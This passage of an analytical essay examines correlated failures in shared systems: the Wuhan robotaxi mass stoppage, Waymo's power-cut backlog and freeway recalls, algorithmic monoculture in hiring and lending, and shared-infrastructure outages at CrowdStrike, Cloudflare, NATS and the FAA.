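Wuhan police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 pm, and traffic officers and Apollo Go staff responded, according to Caixin Global (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that some cars had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. The police said early the next morning that a "system failure" seemed to be the cause, that passengers had got out safely and that nobody was hurt. Reuters attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. The officer also said that the doors would open but some passengers hesitated to get out.

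Passengers' waits varied widely. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) recounts how one passenger saw a message on the car's screen saying that staff should arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, and walked away. A reporter quoted by CarScoops wrote that some people were in the cars for more than an hour and that one needed 30 minutes to reach a customer representative. A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them. Other drivers ran into some of the stationary cars, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, which cites videos posted online.

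Robotaxis that stop together have to wait their turn for repair, as computers did after the CrowdStrike outage. If ten crews each need 20 minutes to reach and clear a car, the last of 100 cars waits three hours and 20 minutes.

The cause is still uncertain. "System failure" was a preliminary judgement and doesn't identify the system. The agent who spoke to the first passenger blamed a network fault. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a built-in rule to stop where they were. This is plausible but not an official finding. A Wuhan transport official promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation, but by early September Baidu still had not disclosed what went wrong, according to FintecDaily.

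If the cars lost their connection, a shared dependency failed, and the driving software may have worked as designed. A faulty update would have been a shared defect, but the two failures would look much the same from the roadside.

### How Chinese regulators responded

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. Later in April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that three agencies had met officials from cities with robotaxis and called on local governments to review their programmes (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). A Reuters article on the report said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand into more cities (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, The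 Standard). Reuters could not confirm the report. Existing services elsewhere kept running, including those of Baidu's competitor Pony.ai.

The freeze lasted about three months. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that China was granting authorisations again. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, but only in outlying districts with simpler roads and lighter traffic.

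A draft national standard, finished in June, deals more directly with what may have happened. It says the driving system must handle the situation safely with what it has on board if communications become unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that met this requirement could get off an elevated road without the network. But every car would still share the same onboard software, and the standard would do nothing about a defect in it.

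### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a related problem three months before Wuhan. On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights on major roads. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

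Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes the car also asks remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, so most evidently coped most of the time. But the requests for confirmation came in a burst that created a backlog, and some cars waited for replies on streets that were already jammed. Waymo introduced the confirmation rule when its fleet was small, and says it had worked well in smaller power cuts.

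Robotaxis can block roads in large numbers when too many need help from remote staff at once. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and 20 remote staff, who can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On a normal day, each car drives for two hours between requests, so the staff receive about 400 an hour and only about seven cars are waiting at any moment. During a power failure, each car needs confirmation after every 15 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 1,200 requests an hour, which is enough to keep 300 cars moving. The other 500 are stopped in the road at any moment, and each stop lasts 25 minutes on average.

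In general, if *N* cars each drive for *a* hours between requests and the staff can answer *r* requests an hour, then once the staff are overloaded, about *N* − *ra* cars are waiting. Doubling the staff in the example would cut the number of waiting cars from 500 to 200, and so would halving the rate of requests per car. But if the company added 200 cars without hiring anyone, the queue would grow by 200.

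Waymo chose to have its cars request human checks less often. It began sending the whole fleet an update that gives the software information about local power cuts, so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help with the backlog, but people may then catch fewer of the software's mistakes. Different people also tend to make different mistakes. With fewer checks, the cars depend less on an overloaded team and more on software they all share.

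Waymo also paused the service during the power cut. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic. It could do this because it could still communicate with the fleet. If Baidu's cars did lose their connection in Wuhan, nobody could have sent them such an instruction.

### Why stopping can be the wrong response

For a single car, stopping is usually a sensible response to uncertainty. A car that can't tell whether a junction is clear does less harm by standing still than by driving into it, and other drivers can go round it. Engineers call this a *minimal risk* response, and an industry source quoted by FintecDaily says it explains the San Francisco stoppages and probably the one in Wuhan.

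A designer who considers only what one car should do will miss the effects of a hundred cars stopping at once. Drivers who go around one stopped car may find another on the next street. The queues behind the stopped cars delay ambulances and the crews on their way to move the cars.

Suppose that pulling over to the kerb without remote help has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a minor collision, and stopping dead in a quiet street has half that chance. A designer considering one car would choose to stop. If 100 cars lose their connection together, having them all pull over adds only about 0.005 expected collisions compared with having them all stop, and it keeps 100 lanes open. That seems a good trade, and the rear-end collisions in Wuhan suggest that stopping on a fast road isn't even the safer choice for one car. (The probabilities are made up, and on some roads there is nowhere to pull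 over.)

A better rule than always pulling over would depend on what has failed. A car that has lost its connection but can still detect its surroundings could leave the road, while one whose perception has failed should stop and wait, however many others have stopped.

### Waymo's recalls

The cars can also keep going when they should stop. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and recall them. For Waymo a recall usually means a software update, since it owns all the cars. It issued at least four in 2026:

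| Recall | What the cars could do | Cars affected | Incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road, but not stop | 3,791 | 1 |
| June | Enter freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | At least 13 |
| November | Enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving | 4,488 | 11 |
| November | Fail to stay stopped for someone directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | At least 1 collision |

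NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the June recall. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone, and on 19 April there were five more such incidents. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made operational changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

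The form lists the defect as present in 100% of the recalled cars, but the 13 incidents involved at most one car in about 300. The number of incidents depended on how many cars came across the kind of construction zone that triggered the defect, so it was a poor guide to how many would have made the mistake. An earthquake that closed freeway lanes across a region would have exposed far more cars to the same problem on the same day.

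The dates also suggest a common cause. Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days, with each day's incidents in a single metropolitan area. When one car misreads a closure, the next car has the same software and is likely to misread it too. Human drivers differ in how they read a road, and some would notice the workers, though badly placed cones can mislead several drivers in a row.

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June, but the improvement didn't last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5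 November. Another Waymo tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Although the order covered only California, Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). This was prudent, because the cars in Phoenix had the same weakness as those in San Francisco, but it meant that a handful of incidents in one state ended freeway service everywhere. The loss was small because passengers could still take other cars, but it would be substantial in a city where most people relied on one company's robotaxis.

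Waymo blames the autumn incidents on unusual circumstances and says none caused a collision or injury. It was still working on a remedy in late November, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

### One fix for every car

A defect shared by a whole fleet can also be repaired across the whole fleet, as in Waymo's flood recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at a lower speed. That same day, Waymo changed the maps and weather limits for all 3,791 cars to keep them out of places and conditions where they were likely to meet a flooded higher-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records this as a temporary measure while Waymo developed a permanent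 one.

Human drivers have no equivalent of a fleet-wide software update. Someone who narrowly escapes from floodwater may never drive into it again, but other drivers in the city learn little from the experience. Recalls of ordinary cars are also slow, because owners have to hear about the defect and often take the car to a dealer. By contrast, Waymo finished updating its cars' response to hand signals on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed that recall.

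A larger fleet also discovers rare problems sooner. If one kind of flooded road turns up once in every 50 million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will take about a year to meet one, on average, and a fleet ten times the size will take about five weeks. What the operator learns from that incident can then protect all the other cars, if the trigger reaches one car before it reaches many. Floods on separate roads tend to happen this way, but a citywide power cut affects many cars at once.

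An inadequate repair also affects every car, and the company may stop looking for the problem because it believes the repair worked. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some would stop for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that every affected car already had the new software. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo had said the remedy was in place.

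How fast a company should send out a change depends on what the change does. The freeway update in June took 13 days to reach all the cars, which left some time to notice a new fault in the first cars updated. The flood restrictions took less than a day, which seems reasonable because they only kept cars away from certain roads. But a restriction that wrongly closed every road in a city could strand the fleet as thoroughly as a lost connection.

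### Crash rates

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure from September 2026 that Rivers quotes. In November, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, put Apollo Go's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Both companies have an interest in the comparison, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads they choose. But even if the true reduction were half what Waymo claims, it would prevent many injuries. Individual crashes still happen, and two federal agencies are investigating one in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

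We can learn little from these figures about simultaneous failures. The police reported no injuries in Wuhan, so the evening when 100 cars blocked main roads there would barely change a count of serious crashes. Li made his claim less than eight months later, and it was consistent with what had happened there. Even if a patient had died because the queues delayed an ambulance, the death wouldn't have counted as a robotaxi crash.

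The crash rate can also look better than it is because the worst day hasn't happened yet. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes a year over a certain mileage, and a robotaxi fleet usually has five. Once in 20 years, on average, a shared fault causes 200 more in one evening. That adds ten a year to the fleet's long-run average, for a total of 15, but five years of records would probably include no such evening. The fleet would still have 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so going back to human drivers would cause more deaths. However, the city's hospitals would have to treat the victims of 200 crashes in one night.

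## One screening model used by many employers and lenders

Suppose a well-qualified person applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the employers make their mistakes independently, all five will reject this person once in 100,000 cases. If all five use the same screening model and it gives them the same answer, they will all reject this person once in ten cases.

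The five employers make about 50,000 wrong rejections among 100,000 good applicants, whether or not they share a model. If their mistakes are independent, the rejections fall on about 41,000 people, only one of whom is rejected by all five employers. With a shared model, they fall on 10,000 people, each of whom is rejected by all five. No employer can distinguish the two cases from its own records, because it rejects a tenth of its good applicants in both and never learns how those people would have done. This makes the failure harder to notice than a crashed computer or a stranded robotaxi.

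Researchers call this situation *algorithmic monoculture*, and many now use the term for similar algorithms as well as identical ones. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, named the resulting harm *outcome homogenisation*. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent. A value of 1 means that people are shut out everywhere no more often than chance would predict. In the example above, the value is 10,000.

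### How a more accurate algorithm can hurt both firms

Employers buy a screening model partly because they expect it to be more accurate than their own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that greater accuracy doesn't always make up for the harm of many employers using the same model.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms and which neither can observe. A firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates, with errors independent of the other recruiter's. Or it can buy a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every buyer. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

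A small invented case shows what can go wrong. There are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A recruiter spots the outstanding candidate 60% of the time and ranks them first, and otherwise ranks them last. The algorithm works the same way but succeeds 80% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate depends on what both firms use:

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
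|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Whatever its rival does, each firm has a better chance of hiring the outstanding candidate with the algorithm, so both buy it. Each then has a 40% chance, compared with 42% if both had kept their recruiters. With two recruiters, the candidate has two chances of being noticed and is hired by one of the firms 84% of the time, compared with 80% when both firms rely on the same algorithm. If one firm used the algorithm and the other a recruiter, that figure would rise to 92%, but the firm with the recruiter would have only a 36% chance of hiring the candidate and would want to switch.

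Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. Their theorem covers any number of candidates and many kinds of ranking error, as long as two conditions hold:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on each list is still better, on average, than the second choice on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, since a careless rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

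The proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. In the invented case this is 75%, where both methods give the firm a 37.5% chance. So when both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as it would by using a recruiter while its rival kept the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm with a recruiter does better when its rival also uses one, so both firms would gain if they both went back to recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than 75%, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if they both used recruiters.

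The harmful range can be narrow. In this example, the two firms would not both adopt an algorithm that was less than 75% accurate, and one that was more than 84% accurate would do better than two recruiters. The theorem guarantees that some harmful level of accuracy exists for any given quality of recruiter, but it does not show that shared algorithms usually do harm. It also assumes that recruiters make independent errors and that candidates accept whatever offer they get. Because one of the three candidates goes without a job in every case, the loss is in the quality of the people hired.

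### Repeated rejection in one vendor's records

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that more than 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. To study what happens when one vendor serves many employers, they obtained records from pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

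These were narrow systems. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or didn't. The researchers did not see the final hiring decisions. They count a missing recommendation as a rejection because positions drew about 2,400 applications on average, and employers could hardly have read them all.

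The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If they had done so independently, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four, and about one in 6,000 of those who applied for ten would have been rejected for all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. My expected figures are rough for any particular applicant, because some positions were harder to get than others.

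The researchers' own calculation, which accounted for each position's rejection rate, also showed more repeated rejection than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

The 4% figure represents about 21 people, since only 522 applicants tried for exactly ten positions. The evidence is much stronger for people who applied for fewer positions, such as the 35,712 who applied for four.

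Occasionally the cause was a single model that two companies used, and 42 of the models served more than one employer. More often, different models produced the same result. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt someone's applications for most of a year.

The researchers had no separate measure of ability, so they couldn't tell how many of these people deserved better. Even independent judges will reject a weak candidate more often than a strong one. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But the fictional applicants were deliberately made about equally appealing,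 apart from traits such as race and age whose effects were being tested. Employers have little reason to agree about applicants who hardly differ, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often independent employers would reject the same real people.

A simulation is more informative. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. Real people apply for a limited range of jobs, so the researchers then restricted each applicant to models for jobs related to the ones they had applied for. The chance of being rejected for every job fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

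The pymetrics records also show how an existing test for racial disparities can miss them when an auditor pools all of a vendor's clients. Under US guidance, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one racial group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Across all positions together, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when each position was tested separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

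### Shared errors in separately built models

Even when employers buy from different vendors, the vendors' models may fail on the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined narrow commercial systems for recognising spoken commands, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text, comparing three companies' systems on each task. On one set of spoken digits, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google got 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings wrong. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent.

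Improving a system did little for the people whom every system failed. When one company's system improved from one year to the next, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on items that both of its rivals got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected. Human experts may be no more varied in their mistakes. Toups and colleagues also found that, in diagnosing skin disease, dermatologists were more likely than the models to succeed or fail on the same cases.

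Shared training data is one likely reason that different models fail the same people. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues used German loan data and American census data to train some sets of models on the same records and others on separate records from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, even where average error rates were nearly identical, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. The failures of image classifiers built on CLIP, a general-purpose vision model, overlapped less than those of classifiers trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photographs. The effects were also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a fairness audit by group can overlook them.

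The evidence on language models comes from general-purpose systems, so it applies to screening only where vendors build their products on such systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two of 71 models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which every firm offers the same job and interviews its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if the firms chose applicants at random.

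Some of that agreement could be correct. If all 20 firms ranked the applicants perfectly, they would interview the same 25% and reject the rest. The 20% therefore measures how much the models agree, not how many good applicants they wrongly exclude.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error on a question was the difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, so the three models together provided about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

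This method produces some correlation even between forecasters who share no bias. If two strangers both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, they will both be off by 50 percentage points in the same direction. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that the shared outcome alone doesn't explain the correlation between the models. But that range comes from earlier research, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to Metaculus's human forecasters, though the test would probably have missed a small effect.

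### Whether uniformity leaves more people without work

Hedden and Raghavan think the critics have overstated the danger, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theorem. They reject the objection about exclusion, find that the one about people's control over their own prospects supports both sides, and give some weight to the one about information.

One reply to the concern about exclusion is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank people. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether the firms use one ranking or ninety. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. With three candidates, two firms and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left without a job, whether the firms share a ranking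 or use separate ones.

This weakens the example of the five employers, which assumes that each employer applies a fixed standard however many vacancies it has. If the number of vacancies is fixed instead, someone else gets the job that a wrongly rejected person would have had. A shared model still changes who goes without a job, but it doesn't necessarily increase the number of people who do.

Hedden and Raghavan extend the argument to credit, reasoning that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. The argument seems weaker here, because a bank that turns down a borrower can put the money into bonds. It doesn't work for the speech recognition that some banks use to verify customers. If every bank's system fails to recognise someone's voice, nobody else is accepted instead. Hedden and Raghavan accept that uniformity could exclude more people where places are unlimited, and leave medicine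 and criminal justice for later work.

They also doubt that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year, since a decent one would take account of new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics records suggest that such changes could take a while to affect the results, because the company reused game results for 330 days.

One worry about control is that a person who fails a universal test can't learn from the rejection and do better elsewhere. Another is that everyone has the same test to game. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good shared system would reward real improvement, and that using a variety of systems also has unfair effects because it favours people who can send out many applications.

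Hedden and Raghavan find more merit in the objections about information. If the shared algorithm is only about as good as each of the algorithms it replaces, firms do better with a variety of algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one. Variety also helps firms discover talent. A system that always picks whoever looks best may reject an unfamiliar kind of candidate and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Several systems with separate records each have a separate chance to collect it. They prove a version of this for repeated choices between two options.

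Even so, they think a shared system could recover most of these benefits by averaging many separate estimates. Such a system did best in their hiring simulations. They concede that it may be impractical, because someone would have to gather all the information the separate firms would have collected. They also expect competition to limit the harm, since a firm can profit by finding good people the shared algorithm overlooks.

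The analysis concerns algorithms that are running normally. A system that averages several algorithms might make better decisions than any one of them, but every employer would then depend on the same program, and a bug in it could affect all of them at once.

### When the same arbitrary rule applies everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to uniformity because it can shut the same people out everywhere. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which Creel co-wrote, summarises their view that this is unfair to those people even if the algorithm is accurate overall. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman hold this view even when the excluded people have no race, gender or other recognised group in common.

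Suppose a model marks applicants down for a habit that has nothing to do with the job. An applicant it rejects can try elsewhere if only one employer uses it, but may be kept out of work altogether if every employer does. Hedden and Raghavan recount the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one company after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

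Jain and colleagues use the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck* to develop the objection. A bottleneck is a narrow point that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. It is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if failing it rules someone out completely. They describe an imaginary society in which only warriors live well and a single contest at age sixteen selects them. Even if the contest picks the best fighters, a child with other talents has a reasonable complaint. They propose creating more routes to success, some with different criteria.

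Hedden and Raghavan reply that fairness may simply require giving a job to the person with the strongest claim to it. Spreading the chances among candidates can even be less fair. If two people's fair chances were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first outright would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

In a later manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that people whom a system shuts out can reasonably reject it if an easy alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to others. This condition is hard to meet for jobs, because helping one applicant usually displaces another. It is much easier to meet when a bank fails to recognise a customer's voice, because a second, different check could let the customer in without shutting anyone else out. The complaint against uniform arbitrary decisions therefore seems strongest where the number of places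 isn't fixed. For jobs, the complaint depends on whether people are entitled to more than one judge, which can't be settled by counting the unemployed.

### Training models to fail on different people

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explores a technical remedy, which is to train *k* models that are each accurate but seldom all fail the same person. The aim is to minimise the *conjunctive error*, the probability that all *k* models get a given person wrong.

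The simplest method is to train each model on its own data. If a model trained on *n* records gets a particular person wrong with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on separate sets of *n* records will all get that person wrong with probability *qᵏ*. With *q* = 0.1 and five models, that probability is again one in 100,000, as in the opening example, but this requires five times as much data.

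Cohen and colleagues prove that some extra data is necessary in the worst case. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people with an unusual background, and the vendor has 1,000 training records. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from the group. If so, every model may reject the group's members, however many models the vendor trains. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 13,800. Reducing the conjunctive error to γ may require an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

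Other errors come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values. For these, a vendor can train several models on the same data and make fresh random choices each time. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the training method is nearly *replicable*. This means that if the vendor keeps the random choices fixed and replaces the data with a new sample from the same population, the prediction about any given person stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. Provided *q* is below one half, the probability that all *k* models fail that person is then at most

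(2*q* + √ρ)*ᵏ*

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the possible samples. With *q* = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the limit is 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples.

A more consistent training method gives more varied models because, if changing the data hardly ever changes a prediction, most of the errors must come from the random choices made in training, and the vendor can make those again.

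However, replicability requires a lot of data. The amount grows roughly with 1/ρ² or faster, and 1/ρ² is 10,000 when ρ is 0.01. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate data sets unless a vendor needs replicability for some other reason. Either way, the vendor would have to give different models to different clients, and might then have to explain to applicants why it recommended them to one bank and not another.

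The guarantees also assume that the models receive enough information about a person to determine the right answer. pymetrics already trained its models on different employees for different clients, and the models still rejected many of the same people, probably in part because they all judged applicants on the same twelve games. If those games don't measure what makes someone good at a job, dividing up the training records won't help, and some employers would need to assess applicants differently.

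## What the cases share, and which safeguards would have limited them

On 13 November 2026, the day after Microsoft's email outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a nationwide *ground stop*, which keeps aircraft from taking off. The network linking its control centres had become unreliable. The table compares this failure with the other cases.

| Case | What the copies shared | Trigger | Time to spread | Share affected | Fallback | Time to repair |
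|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATS flight planning, August 2023 | One program in primary and backup | One flight plan | 20 seconds | Both copies | Typing plans in by hand, at a thirteenth of normal capacity | Just over 4 hours |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A defect in the sensor and one stream of detection files | A new file | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers, under 1% of those running Windows | Manual procedures at each customer | 10 days for 99% of sensors |
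| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A defect in the proxy and one settings file | A file that was too long | Minutes | The whole network | Bypassing Cloudflare | About 3 hours for most traffic |
| Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025 | One team of remote staff | A power cut | Not published | Some of the city's cars | Parking the cars, then bringing them back to depots | Not published |
| Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026 | Possibly a network connection | Unknown | Not published | At least 100 cars | Company staff and traffic police | Nearly 2 hours for one passenger, 4 months for the service |
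| Exchange Online, November 2026 | A defect in the gateway servers, and their traffic | Heavy load | About 20 minutes | Over 80% of gateway servers | The telephone, or Teams where it worked | 18 to 24 hours |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | One telecommunications network | Installation of one device | Not published | 17 of 22 control centres | Backup lines, which also became unreliable | Nearly 5 hours |
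| pymetrics hiring models, 2018 to 2022 | Twelve games and one stored set of results per applicant | A poor performance | As fast as the person applied | 10% of people with four applications, rejected for all four | Employers who used other methods | Up to 330 days |

Where both times are known, repair took far longer than the spread: about 50 times as long at Microsoft, 180 times after the CrowdStrike file and 700 times at NATS. Most of the triggers were ordinary events, and nobody has shown that an attacker caused any of them.

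The cases differ in whether a recent change preceded the failure. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had sent out a file minutes before, but Microsoft's defect had been in place since the summer, and nobody had changed the NATS program. They also differ in whether engineers could reach the failed machines remotely, which explains much of the difference in recovery time between Cloudflare (three hours) and CrowdStrike (ten days).

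### What staged release would have caught

Staged release would almost certainly have contained the CrowdStrike outage. Computers crashed soon after loading the file, so the fault would have shown up in the first group within minutes. If that group had been a random 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, 85,000 would still have needed repair, which is a good reason to release updates to the supplier's own machines first. The fault in McAfee's 2010 update would have shown up just as quickly, as long as the first group included computers running the version of Windows that the update disabled.

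Cloudflare could have limited its November 2025 outage by releasing the feature file in stages, although this would have been harder than staging an ordinary release because the company rebuilt the file every five minutes. If each version took an hour to reach the whole network, a dozen versions would be in use at once, and an engineer who saw errors would first have to work out which servers had which version. A half-finished change had already misled Cloudflare's engineers that day by making the errors come and go.

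None of this would have helped at NATS, which had only two copies of the program and no new release. NATS told the CAA's review panel that the program had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of waypoints. At 800 plans an hour, day and night, that takes over two years, so a trial of a few weeks would probably have found nothing. Microsoft staged its update and still installed the defect everywhere. In San Francisco, the trigger came from the power grid. In hiring, the first group of employers would have noticed nothing wrong, because a wrongly rejected applicant looks like any other rejected applicant.

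The ground stop showed a different limit of staging. Staging restricts how many copies can have a fault, but one faulty copy can be enough to disrupt a shared network. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, had put only 69 of more than 3,600 planned new routers into operation, according to *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* (Wilkinson, 2026). A problem at one site still disrupted most of the country's control centres.

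*L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) reports the government's statement that 68 similar devices installed earlier had caused no problems, but *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* (Funk, 2026) mentions one in Texas that had also malfunctioned. Even 68 installations without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 4.3%. At a rate of 4%, the full programme of 3,600 would produce more than 140 failures.

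### The pressure to patch quickly

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare skipped staging for some files because attackers change their methods quickly. The pressure to release updates without delay has grown now that AI tools can find software flaws fast and cheaply. Reuters' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Qualys that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle".

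Releasing more patches raises the chance of a bad one, even if each patch is as reliable as before. If one patch in 10,000 causes a serious failure, a month with 60 patches has a 0.6% chance of including one, and a month with 1,200 has an 11% chance.

When Reuters published its article, the causes of that November's outages were still unclear, and several experts suspected hurried patching. That concern is reasonable, but later findings don't support it for the two outages in the table. Microsoft's defect arrived in an update that had taken weeks to roll out, and the ground stop followed an equipment upgrade.

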